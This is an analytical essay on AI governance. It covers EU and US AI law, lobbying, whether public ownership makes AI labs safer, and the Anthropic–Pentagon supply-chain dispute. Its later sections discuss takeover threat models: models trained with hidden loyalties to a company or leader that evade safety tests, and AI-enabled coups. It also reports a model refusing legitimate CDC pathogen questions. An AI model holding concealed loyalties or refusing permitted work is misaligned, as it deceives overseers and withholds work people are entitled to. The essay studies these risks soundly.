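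Scientists overwhelmingly agree that people are causing climate change, and they can measure the cause in tonnes of carbon dioxide. AI researchers still disagree about basic questions of timing. In November 2026 Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave a 65 percent chance of what he calls "minimal AGI" before 2028. The same week the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median estimate of 2040 for the full automation of work. The two forecasts are about somewhat different things, but an official who listened to Erdil could reasonably spend much longer on a law than one who listened to Legg.

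More agreement would help, but climate policy shows that it is not enough. Governments agreed about climate change for decades and still postponed most of the emissions cuts.

### The AI laws so far

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before most people had heard of a large language model. ChatGPT appeared while the Act was still being negotiated by legislators, who then added rules for general-purpose models. The Act entered into force in August 2024. Its first bans applied from February 2025, and its duties for general-purpose models applied from August 2025. The Commission gained the power to enforce those duties in August 2026.

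The duties for high-risk systems, such as AI that screens job applicants, were also due to start on August 2, 2026. Days before the deadline, an amendment postponed most of them to December 2, 2027, and those for AI built into products such as medical devices to August 2028. One reason was that the detailed technical standards were not ready.

METR reported in November 2026 that the time horizon of leading AI models was doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. At that rate, the time horizon would double about 4.4 times during the 16-month postponement, making it about 22 times as long. If the best model could complete a one-hour task on the original date, the best model on the new date could complete a task of about 22 hours.

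The same arithmetic gives a sense of how other public decisions would look at this pace.

| Decision | Time taken | Doublings at METR's pace | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warp Speed, from launch to first authorised vaccine | 7 months | 1.9 | 4 times |
| The EU's postponement | 16 months | 4.4 | 22 times |
| California's frontier AI law, from the first bill to a law in force | 23 months | 6.4 | 84 times |
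| The Montreal Protocol, from the ozone hole to signature | 28 months | 7.8 | 220 times |

The trend may not last. METR's earlier estimate, from March 2025, was a doubling every seven months, and at that rate task length would grow only fivefold during the postponement. METR also measures mostly software tasks, and a model's danger does not rise in proportion to the length of the tasks it can do. The postponed EU duties cover uses such as hiring and credit. Keeping records of how a hiring tool works is just as sensible for a more capable tool, so delaying these duties does less harm than delaying the rules for frontier models would. The amendment left those rules in place.

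The amendment also showed that the EU can act quickly on a visible harm. It banned apps that make fake nude pictures of real people from December 2, 2026. Less than a year earlier, users of xAI's Grok chatbot had caused an outcry by flooding the social network X with sexualised pictures of women.

American states have moved faster than Congress. California's governor vetoed a frontier AI bill in September 2024 and signed a lighter one a year later, which took effect in January 2026. California's rules for companion chatbots and a broader AI law in Texas took effect on the same day. New York's law on frontier models, signed in December 2025, applies from January 2027. Colorado passed a law against AI discrimination in 2024 but later postponed its start date.

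Congress has passed very little AI legislation. The Take It Down Act of May 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and the House approved it by 409 votes to 2. That July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a budget bill of a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. For frontier models, there is still only the voluntary review and whatever the president can do under older laws.

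The most drastic bill is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The libertarian magazine Reason argued that it would criminalise AI that people use today. In November Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. The original bill will lapse in January, as will Sanders's bill on public shareholding.

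Legislatures have acted within a year or two on harms with identifiable victims, such as fake nude pictures, but have been slower and more hesitant to act on dangers that are still hypothetical. This is roughly what one would expect from Healy and Malhotra's study.

### Lobbying and the 2026 midterms

AI companies and their investors started spending on elections early. Leading the Future, a campaign group that opposes strict state regulation, said it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025. Its main backers include Marc Andreessen's investment firm and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Meta set up its own groups to influence state elections. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want AI safeguards.

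Funding was more one-sided in the climate debate than it is in the AI debate. When a large AI company funds the pro-regulation side's campaigns, it makes it harder for other AI companies to tell legislators that the industry cannot operate under a rule.

The companies have also been more open than Exxon was. Their leaders say in public that AI could be catastrophic, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both asked for compulsory testing. But a company can support regulation in general and still fight each particular bill. Exxon endorsed a carbon tax for years, and in 2021 Greenpeace secretly filmed one of its lobbyists saying that the tax would never happen and that it was a good talking point. Exxon said the lobbyist did not speak for the company. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. How the companies treat a federal bill with a real chance of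 passing will be a better test of their sincerity than any blueprint.

The industry got less than it had hoped for from this spending in the November 2026 midterm elections. Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. Candidates of both parties had campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots, and electricity bills that they blamed on data centres. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, judged that the industry's campaign groups had done poorly and the pro-safety groups well, though AI did not seem to have decided many votes outside some local contests. Few voters ranked AI among their top concerns.

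Transformer now considers strong legislation on AI much more likely. The law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. But President Trump could still veto a bill. Even if he signed it, a federal bill introduced in January 2027 that moved as fast as California's did would take effect in December 2028, after the next presidential election.

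## Whether public ownership makes dangerous technology safer

A government that owned an AI company could order it to be more careful without waiting for a new law. Supporters of nationalising AI companies also hope that a public lab would take fewer risks because it would have no shareholders to satisfy. But profit gives people reasons both to run things well and to cut corners, and government employees face pressures of their own.

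### Why the owner matters

In *The Proper Scope of Government* (1997), Hart, Shleifer and Vishny asked when a government should provide a service itself and when it should pay a private firm to do so, using prisons as their main example. Ownership matters because no contract can list every situation a guard might face, and whoever owns the prison decides what the contract leaves open. If a contract could spell out everything the government wanted, ownership would make no difference, because the government could demand the same things from a company as from its own staff.

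In their theory, a single manager runs the prison and can put effort into two things. Effort *e* on cutting costs saves *c(e)* but lowers quality by *b(e)*. Effort *i* on improving quality is worth *β(i)* to the public, after subtracting the cost of running the improvement. Leaving out fixed payments such as the manager's salary, the gains are:

- to society: *c(e)* − *b(e)* + *β(i)* − *e* − *i*
- to a private owner: *c(e)* + ½*β(i)* − *e* − *i*
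- to a public manager: ½*λ*[*c(e)* − *b(e)* + *β(i)*] − *e* − *i*

A private owner keeps all the money saved by cutting costs and can ignore the harm the cuts cause, because the contract doesn't forbid them. The owner earns nothing from an improvement unless the government agrees to pay for it, in which case the theory assumes they split the improvement's value equally.

A public manager needs the government's permission for either change, so the government can weigh the harm before agreeing. But it could take the manager's idea and have somebody else carry it out. Without this particular manager, the government would lose a share *λ* of the gain, and the manager receives half of that share.

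Suppose the manager could hire cheaper guards. This would save $10 million but do $9 million of harm through extra violence, and it would take $2 million worth of effort. The manager could also design a training scheme worth $6 million, which would take another $2 million worth of effort.

| | Gain to society | Gain to a private owner | Gain to a replaceable public manager (*λ* = 0.5) | Gain to an irreplaceable public manager (*λ* = 1) |
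|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper guards | −$1m | $8m | −$1.75m | −$1.5m |
| Better training | $4m | $1m | −$0.5m | $1m |
| Society's total, if each does only what pays | $4m at best | $3m | $0 | $4m |

The private owner makes both changes, the replaceable public manager makes neither, and the irreplaceable public manager introduces only the training. If the training were worth only $3 million, nobody would introduce it, and public ownership would be $1 million better because it avoids the cheaper guards.

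More generally, private ownership does better in this theory when cutting costs hardly harms quality, or when there is little to cut and public employees have weak incentives. Public ownership does better when the harm to quality nearly cancels out the savings and either improvements matter little or public employees have about as strong an incentive to make them as private owners. Private ownership is always cheaper, but its quality can be higher or lower than under public ownership.

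Hart and colleagues concluded that private firms should collect rubbish and build weapons, since a government can specify what a weapon must do and then test it. But they leaned towards keeping prisons public. Private prisons were perhaps 10 percent cheaper, but one in Tennessee reported 214 injuries in 15 months, compared with 21 and 51 at two state prisons, although the prisons may have counted injuries differently.

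### Applying the theory to frontier AI

Hart and colleagues did not discuss AI, and applying their theory to it takes some interpretation. Frontier developers sell mostly to the public rather than to the government. But Hart and colleagues pointed out that a regulation can serve the same function as a contract, so it still matters how much of safety a rule can specify.

Rules can require many safety measures that an inspector can check, such as testing models for help with biological weapons, hiring an auditor or locking down the model weights. It is much harder to require testers to try hard, or managers to listen when an engineer is uneasy. The American Correctional Association had 463 standards for prisons, but they mostly required written procedures without specifying what the procedures should contain. Laws that let AI companies design their own safety frameworks have a similar weakness.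 OpenAI's monitor for its internal agents had gaps, but it would have satisfied a rule that only required a monitor.

Making AI safe also requires a lot of invention, because nobody yet knows how to show that a much more advanced model is safe. In the theory, the need for invention favours private ownership, but only because the government pays the owner half the value of each improvement. An AI lab's customers have little reason to pay for safeguards that protect strangers, so a private lab may do too little research on them. A government could fund that research without owning the lab.

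In the theory, the best AI researchers would have good incentives even as public employees because they are hard to replace. But the theory assumes they stay, and they could leave for a rival. *Soft Budget Constraints and the Property Rights Theory of Ownership* also attributes public managers' weak incentives to governments' greater willingness to cover overspending, rather than to the managers being replaceable. If that is right, irreplaceable staff would not solve the problem.

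The theory fits catastrophic risk least well. It assumes that the harm from a cost cut never exceeds the savings, which excludes a company that skips a safeguard worth ten times its price. It also assumes that the government can foresee the harm, even if it couldn't prove it in court, and so could pay the owner not to make a very harmful cut. With AI, officials might not learn of the cut until after an accident. That is a reason to have government staff inside the lab, but the government could send inspectors without owning the lab.

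So cost-cutting in frontier AI could do great harm, but the field also greatly needs innovation. Hart and colleagues said the same of schools and hospitals, and their theory did not clearly show whether public or private ownership was better for either.

### When owners care more about profit

Nuclear power offers evidence from a technology that can cause a disaster. From the late 1990s, American utilities sold about half of the country's commercial reactors to independent companies that sold electricity at market prices. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared safety changes at those reactors with changes at the ones utilities kept. The measures included unplanned power changes, fires, serious enforcement actions and workers' radiation exposure.

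Safety did not get worse after the sales and may have improved, even though the reactors produced more electricity. Hausman suggests that the new owners had more to lose from an accident. A utility with regulated prices could recover many of its costs from customers, but an independent company lost profits every day its reactor was shut.

The improvement may not be real. In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* (2019), Lei and Tsai corrected what they considered problems with the data and methods, and found a much smaller effect on emergency shutdowns. The effect was no longer statistically significant when they excluded 2008 and 2009. Hausman replied in *Comment* (2019). Even Lei and Tsai's figures, though, show little sign that the sales made reactors more dangerous.

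This study compares private owners with a weaker profit motive to private owners with a stronger one. According to *Electricity market deregulation and environmental regulation* (2019), the sellers were regulated utilities that already belonged to investors. The study therefore didn't test whether private ownership is safer than public ownership, although people sometimes cite it as evidence for that.

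Private-equity firms, which buy companies and try to raise their profits, brought a similar change to American nursing homes, with much worse results. *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2021) draws on records of 4.2 million Medicare patients who had short stays in for-profit homes. Private-equity firms bought 1,674 of the roughly 12,400 homes between 2000 and 2017.

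Healthier patients tended to go to these homes after the sale, which could hide a decline in care. To account for this, Gupta and colleagues used patients' distance from the homes, which partly determines who enters a private-equity home because patients usually choose a home nearby. They estimated that going to a private-equity home raised a patient's risk of dying during the stay or the next 90 days by 11 percent, while a simpler comparison gave about 2 percent. The new owners also cut the hours of front-line nursing assistants by 3 percent.

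The results may differ because poor safety costs some owners more than others. A reactor earns nothing while it is shut, and a regulator can order the owner to shut it. Nursing homes receive about three-quarters of their revenue from the government, and patients respond weakly, if at all, to published ratings of their care, so poor care may cost the owner little. Frontier AI companies face both situations. A company whose model deletes a customer's files will lose sales, just as a reactor's owner loses revenue when it keeps breaking down. But a company that skimps on safeguards against biological weapons may lose no revenue for years.

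Hausman's main caveats also matter for AI. She could count small incidents but could not measure the risk of a meltdown, and she thought her explanation depended on a strong regulator that could close an unsafe plant. Scrutiny before a plant opens may also help. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) found that American reactors that had longer licensing reviews later reported fewer safety events, after adjusting for many other differences.

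### Public and private operators side by side

Stockholm's ambulances allow a direct comparison of public and private operators. Private companies and a public one both serve the county, and dispatchers generally send the nearest ambulance regardless of who owns it. In *The Quality and Efficiency of Public and Private Firms*, Knutsson and Tyrefors (2022) compared patients who called from the same block, about 190 by 140 metres, so whether they got a public or a private crew was close to chance.

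The private crews set off 8 percent faster and reached patients 7 percent faster. Their contracts covered response times, with possible fines for slow departures, but not patient survival. Patients of private crews were 1.4 percent more likely to die within three years, which Knutsson and Tyrefors put at about 420 extra deaths a year. The private crews also left 32 percent more patients at home. The companies seem to have saved money by hiring less capable staff and training them less.

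This is almost exactly what Hart and colleagues' theory predicts. It suggests that a private AI lab might do very well on the tests a regulator required while neglecting what they don't cover. A better contract might have prevented the deaths. Tyrefors leads IFN's *Procure Better* project, which studies whether stricter requirements solved the problem.

Private provision did better in Swedish elderly care. *Privatization and Quality* (Bergman, Johansson and colleagues, 2014) studied Swedish municipalities from 1990 to 2009, about a third of which brought in private providers. It compared changes in deaths among people over 70 with changes among people in their sixties, who rarely live in nursing homes. Mortality in the older group fell by 1.7 percent where municipalities had opened care to private firms. Competition arrived along with the private firms, so the study can't separate the effect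 of private ownership from that of competition.

Public operators may also be worse at following safety rules. Konisky and Teodoro (2016), in *When Governments Regulate Governments*, compared how well public and private facilities complied with two American environmental laws. They used records for about 3,100 power plants and 1,000 hospitals from 2000 to 2011, and for nearly 4,300 water utilities from 2010 to 2013. The table shows how public facilities differed from similar private ones.

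| Outcome | Public facilities, compared with private |
|---|---|
| Breaking clean-air rules in a given year | 9% more likely |
| High-priority clean-air violations | 20% more likely |
| Violations of health limits for drinking water | 14% more |
| Failures to test drinking water or report the results | 29% more |
| Fines for clean-air violations | 20% less likely |
| Formal action over drinking-water violations | 3% less likely (not statistically significant) |

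The differences for clean air are small in absolute terms, at around one percentage point a year, and they were no longer statistically significant when Konisky and Teodoro included every kind of large polluter. The results for drinking water are stronger.

Konisky and Teodoro think that public managers have more trouble paying for compliance than private firms do, because they must ask politicians for the money, and that public bodies are harder for regulators to punish. Taxpayers or customers pay a city's fine, and the Environmental Protection Agency can hardly threaten to close the US Navy. A public body can also appeal to its political allies. When the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, lost a lawsuit over the Tellico Dam's threat to an endangered species, Congress exempted the dam.

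A government-owned AI lab would probably have even more powerful allies than a dam. If officials believed the lab was keeping the country ahead of China, a regulator who wanted to stop a training run might have to argue with the president. Besides privatisation, Konisky thought governments could give public agencies stronger incentives and more help to comply, according to Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015).

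### The Atomic Energy Commission

From 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission was responsible for both promoting nuclear power and making sure it was safe. It also owned the country's factories for nuclear weapons material. In December 1949 one of them, at Hanford in Washington state, deliberately released radioactive iodine to help the Air Force learn to detect Soviet plutonium production, and people who lived downwind didn't find out until 1986.

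The commission was also reluctant to publish bad news about civilian reactors. A study it released in 1957 estimated that a severe accident could kill 3,400 people. Researchers who updated the study in the mid-1960s found that the worst case could be about 45,000 deaths. The commission did not publish the update, and its papers on the subject became public only in 1973. Unlike Exxon when it played down climate change, the commission had no profits to protect, but it wanted nuclear power to succeed.

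Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974, giving the development of nuclear power to one new agency and safety to another, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (Rothwell 1992, *Can Nuclear Power Compete*). The regulator now had a clearer purpose but too few people, and Rothwell writes that accidents and a fast-changing industry overwhelmed its staff.

Until after the Fukushima disaster of 2011, Japan's nuclear regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. A parliamentary inquiry blamed the disaster on collusion between the government, the regulator and the plant's private owner. The only other nuclear accident with the same severity rating, at Chernobyl in 1986, happened at a plant that the Soviet state designed, owned and inspected. Two accidents are far too few to show which kind of ownership is safer, but in both countries the inspectors lacked independence.

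The US agency that tests AI models, CAISI, is part of the Commerce Department, whose main purpose is to help American business grow. The department might therefore face a milder version of the Atomic Energy Commission's conflict even if the government never owned shares in an AI company.

### Challenger

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after its launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people on board. A rubber seal in one of its booster rockets had failed in the cold. The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the private company that made the boosters, had advised NASA not to launch below 53°F (12°C). NASA managers challenged the advice. Thiokol's managers then overruled their engineers, and the shuttle took off at about 36°F (2°C).

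NASA, a public agency with no shareholders, was still under pressure to meet a schedule. It had told Congress that the shuttle would fly often and cheaply, and it was aiming for 24 flights a year after managing nine in 1985. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident, found that some engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights over the life of the program.

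Hart and colleagues' theory leaves out this kind of pressure. Under the theory, public employees have little reason to cut costs, but NASA's managers had a strong reason to launch on time, because the agency's budget and reputation depended on it. A government AI project racing a foreign rival would face similar pressure, perhaps from the president.

The accident shows that a government can own the vehicle, have the final say over the launch, hear a specific warning from the people who built the part, and still go ahead. It doesn't show that a private space agency would have been safer, because commercial pressure also contributed: Thiokol wanted to keep its largest customer happy. Thiokol's engineers could at least point to a particular seal and temperature, but someone worried about an AI model may only be able to say that it has been behaving oddly, which is much easier for a manager to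 dismiss.

### Who would inspect a public AI lab

Public ownership would be safer if someone outside the lab could stop its work. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a single government project with a civilian-led board that would have this power.

America's national laboratories have weaker outside supervision. The Energy Department, which owns most of them, largely regulates their nuclear safety itself. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which Congress created in 1988 to oversee the department's nuclear weapons sites, can investigate problems and recommend changes but cannot order them. If OpenAI and Anthropic became national laboratories under the same arrangement, their outside inspector would have less power over them than the European Commission already has over private AI developers, whose models it can order off the European market.

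## Whether a company or a state is more dangerous with powerful AI

An inspector who can only make recommendations offers little protection against a lab's mistakes, and even less against people who want to misuse its AI. Whoever controlled an AI far more capable than everyone else's could use it to take or keep power. A company would start with the AI but without an army, police or the right to tax. A government already has all three, but it depends on many people to carry out its orders.

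### How a company could outgrow the state

In *Could a company overpower nations?*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues that governments will need AI to protect them from AI, much as police need cars to catch criminals who have cars. Software developers already use AI to find and patch flaws that other AI could exploit. Auditors may come to need AI to detect AI-assisted fraud, and armies to defend against other armies' AI.

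This dependence is less dangerous while several suppliers are about equally good. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of each other for the past couple of years. But Cotra expects a few months to matter much more once AI greatly speeds up AI research. If capability, on some measure, doubles every year, a developer three months ahead has models that are 19 percent more capable, but if it doubles every month, they are eight times as capable. Other developers' AI may then not be good enough to check what the leader's AI is doing.

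The leader could then gain power by selling its AI to the police and the military. If it had trained the AI to put the company or its chief executive first, Cotra writes, the government would in effect be full of double agents. Or it could sell nothing and use its best AI to develop weapons that threatened the US military.

In the early 1800s the East India Company, a London trading firm, ruled much of India with a private army of about 260,000, roughly twice the size of Britain's. Parliament began to regulate the company in 1773 but did not take over its territories until 1858, after the company's Indian soldiers had rebelled, which AI soldiers loyal to the company might never have done.

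But the East India Company grew powerful thousands of miles from Parliament, whereas American police could reach the offices of OpenAI and Anthropic in minutes. In June 2026 a single letter from the Commerce Department led Anthropic to switch off two of its models. A company that designed a new weapon would also still have to build it, which takes factories and time. Cotra's scenario therefore requires either very fast progress or officials who don't know how far ahead the company is. Officials are less likely to know this if the company uses its best model only internally.

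One remedy would be to keep several companies level. Cotra doubts that anyone could arrange this precisely, and a tighter race would leave each company less time for safety. Cotra is more interested in two rules, with an outside body to check that companies follow them:

- A company must sell to anyone whatever model it uses internally.
- A company must train its models to obey the law rather than the company, and must make it hard for the chief executive or anyone else to secretly train them otherwise.

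The first rule conflicts with the caution that other people want from AI companies. It would have required Anthropic to either sell Mythos to everyone, despite the model's skill at cyberattacks, or stop using it. A narrower rule could require companies to give access to several independent public bodies instead of every customer. This would do less to stop a company from gaining a commercial advantage, but it would let somebody outside the company see what its best model can do.

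### How a ruler could do without soldiers and officials

On the night of December 3, 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Enough legislators got into the building to vote against the declaration within about three hours. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the following April, it partly credited that vote to citizens who had resisted and to soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly.

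In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove the protection that comes from leaders needing other people's cooperation. A head of state or a general could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to one person. The danger is greatest in states, because they have armies and civil services to automate.

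Davidson and colleagues also describe two dangers that could come from a company as easily as from a government. The leaders of an AI project could give their models hidden loyalties that safety tests fail to detect. A small group could also have exclusive access to AI that is far better than everyone else's at planning, persuasion or cyberattacks. A single national project would increase the second danger, because no other developer would have a comparable model.

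An illegal order is more likely to fail when it needs many people to obey it. Suppose a president needs ten commanders to carry one out, and each has an 80 percent chance of obeying. If they decide independently, there is only an 11 percent chance that all ten obey, though real commanders watch each other, so the chance could be much higher. If a single AI system runs all ten units, the president needs only that system to obey. But if the system reliably refused illegal orders, it would stop all ten units at once, a safeguard that human commanders could not guarantee.

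The outcome depends on who trains the system and who checks it. Davidson and colleagues want AI developers to instruct their models not to help with a coup and to have auditors look for hidden loyalties. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that no one company or official controls all of it.

No one has carried out such a coup, and AI could not yet replace an army. Government offices are likely to change first, because AI can already do a good deal of paperwork. A government could replace the officials who leak, object to or delay orders they think are wrong well before it could replace its soldiers.

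### Checks on companies and states

The same kinds of people restrain companies and governments, but with different powers.

| Check | On a company | On a state | As AI replaces human labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courts | Can fine it or jail its executives | Can strike down orders, but need officials to comply | Weaker against a state |
| Elections | Work only through laws and regulators | Can remove its leaders | Weaker if leaders no longer need officials to accept the result |
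| Rivals | Competing developers | Opposition parties, other branches of government, foreign states | Weaker if one developer or country pulls far ahead |
| Employees | Can quit, object or leak | Can refuse, resign or leak | Much weaker for both |
| Investors | Can withhold money or sell | Lenders and taxpayers have some similar influence | Weaker if AI brings in enough money |
| The press | Can cost it customers | Can cost it votes | Weaker with fewer human sources |

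Employees stand to lose the most influence as AI takes over research, because their power comes from being needed. OpenAI's staff reversed the board's decision to fire Sam Altman in 2023 by threatening to leave. A company whose AI did most of the research could have let them go. Employees don't always use their power to promote caution, but they are the people most likely to notice that someone is training a model to serve the chief executive.

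Fewer employees would also mean fewer people who could talk to a journalist or testify in court. Courts would keep their formal powers over a government, but judges cannot enforce a ruling by force and rely on officials to obey it, even when those officials may dislike it.

Investors are less certain to lose their influence. Frontier developers need outside money as long as their costs grow faster than their sales, but a company that could pay for its own chips would have less reason to listen to shareholders. Similarly, a government that no longer relied on taxing wages could have less reason to listen to its citizens. Political scientists have long argued that rulers with large oil revenues answer less to their citizens for this reason, though they disagree about how strong the effect is.

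A government can also check a company by arresting its executives, but no higher authority can arrest the government's own leaders if they have captured the courts and the police. The comparison therefore depends heavily on whether elections still work.

### The contract with the Pentagon

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon tested several of these checks. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after vetting it for 18 months, and in July 2025 signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. The terms allowed Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and help with offensive cyber operations, but did not allow mass surveillance of Americans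 or lethal autonomous warfare.

That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on a Pentagon platform called GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. It said that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that surveillance law had not caught up with AI. A supplier is well placed to judge whether its product is reliable but has no special authority on what surveillance law should be, although it can still decline to take part.

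Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said other suppliers would never hold "any veto power" over the Pentagon. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats were hard to reconcile, since one implied that the company was a danger to national security and the other that it was essential to it.

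Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the label and told military contractors that they could not do any business with Anthropic.

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. Altman said the agreement ruled out domestic mass surveillance and kept people responsible for the use of force. But it allowed all lawful uses, so its limits relied heavily on existing law. Amodei told his staff that the agreement's safeguards were "safety theater".

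Negotiations with Anthropic continued even after Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3. Anthropic received notice of it on March 4, and that same morning Emil Michael, the Pentagon official handling the talks, emailed Amodei a new draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had labelled Anthropic under two different laws, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts.

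| | Section 3252, a defence procurement law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What the risk is | Sabotage, malicious changes or other subversion | Includes manipulating a product so that it fails to work |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| Ruling | August 27, 2026, for Anthropic | September 25, 2026, for the Pentagon, by 2 to 1 |

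In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin had already suspended the measures in March, 27 days after Trump's order. In August she found that the government's whole rationale was a four-page memo by Michael, which the government had partly abandoned. The memo had warned of backdoors, but Anthropic could not access a model once the Pentagon was running it. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust a company that had criticised it so publicly.

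Lin ruled that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for protected speech, denied it a fair hearing and misused the law. She accepted that the Pentagon could buy AI from any supplier it chose. Her order also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's instruction to contractors. *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (Weinger, 2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

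The appeals court in Washington considered only the label under the 2018 law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as holding that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", so the company's good intentions did not help it. Its inability to alter a model in use did not help either, because the Pentagon would eventually need newer versions, which Anthropic shapes in training. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) adds that the majority worried that an overly restricted model could shut down and cause a military operation to fail.

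ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She also warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to choose between agreeing to the Pentagon's demands and risking the designation.

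The different wording of the two laws explains much of the disagreement, and the majority in Washington said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower one. But the courts also disagreed about motive. Lin thought the government had punished Anthropic for speaking out, while the majority thought the Pentagon had excluded it for refusing an essential contract term.

The majority's explanation is plausible for the measure it reviewed, since a customer might well drop a supplier over such a term. It doesn't explain the broader measures Lin reviewed. A contract dispute with the Pentagon gave the federal housing finance agency no reason to stop using Claude, and gave Hegseth no reason to bar contractors from doing unrelated business with the company.

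On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse wrote on November 20 that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). For now the label under the 2018 law keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's systems, and Lin's order protects the rest of Anthropic's business.

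### What each side could do to the other

The government could do a lot of damage quickly. Within a week, the Treasury and several other agencies had stopped using Claude, and over a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic with worries about the label. The company feared losing billions of dollars in 2026 revenue if the measures stood. The contract itself mattered much less. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, Anthropic expected about $18 billion in revenue that year, some 90 times the contract's full value.

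Anthropic survived, partly because of the courts. Its lawsuit also made the government clarify its orders. According to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, Justice Department lawyers told Lin's court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, which Hegseth's announcement had seemed to forbid. But court protection was slow and incomplete. In April the appeals court refused to suspend the other label while it heard the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court reasoned that the label posed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" during a war.

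The Pentagon depended on Anthropic more than its threats suggested. Until days before the deadline, Claude was the only large language model cleared for classified work. The Internet Governance Project, a research group, reports that US forces used Claude in the attack on Iran on February 28, less than 24 hours after the president's ban. In April, federal officials were discussing how to work with Anthropic on Mythos. Understanding AI pointed out that the government might be able to use the Defense Production Act to make the company train a new model, but had no way to make it do the job well.

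Yet Anthropic had little control over how the Pentagon used the models it already had. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts and had no technical way to enforce its two limits.

Other checks also worked unevenly. A rival undercut Anthropic within hours, but employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, as did former military leaders, civil-liberties groups, investors and 149 former judges. The Pentagon still won, although the Clearinghouse's docket lists more than a dozen briefs for Anthropic and one for the Pentagon.

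People who distrust government control cite the case because officials used national-security powers against a company that had criticised them. It illustrates Ball's distinction between government control and democratic control. People who distrust the companies cite it because an unelected supplier tried to restrict what an elected government's armed forces could lawfully do. Joel Thayer, who also wrote the brief for the Pentagon, objected in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty such attempts cause when the military depends on the product. Both descriptions are accurate, but they concern different acts, the government's punishment of the company and the company's refusal.

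The Internet Governance Project wants companies to have a larger role in governing AI, with legal protection from retaliation, because a company that refuses work on its own will lose it to one that accepts. But it thinks the Pentagon was right to worry about limits built into the model. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Claude refused to answer some of the agency's questions about pathogens, though Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

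### Whether refusing is a kind of power

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". In Anthropic's defence, a supplier's refusal blocks some uses of one product but gives the supplier no new powers. Turning the Pentagon down did not let Anthropic order a strike, choose a target or read anyone's messages.

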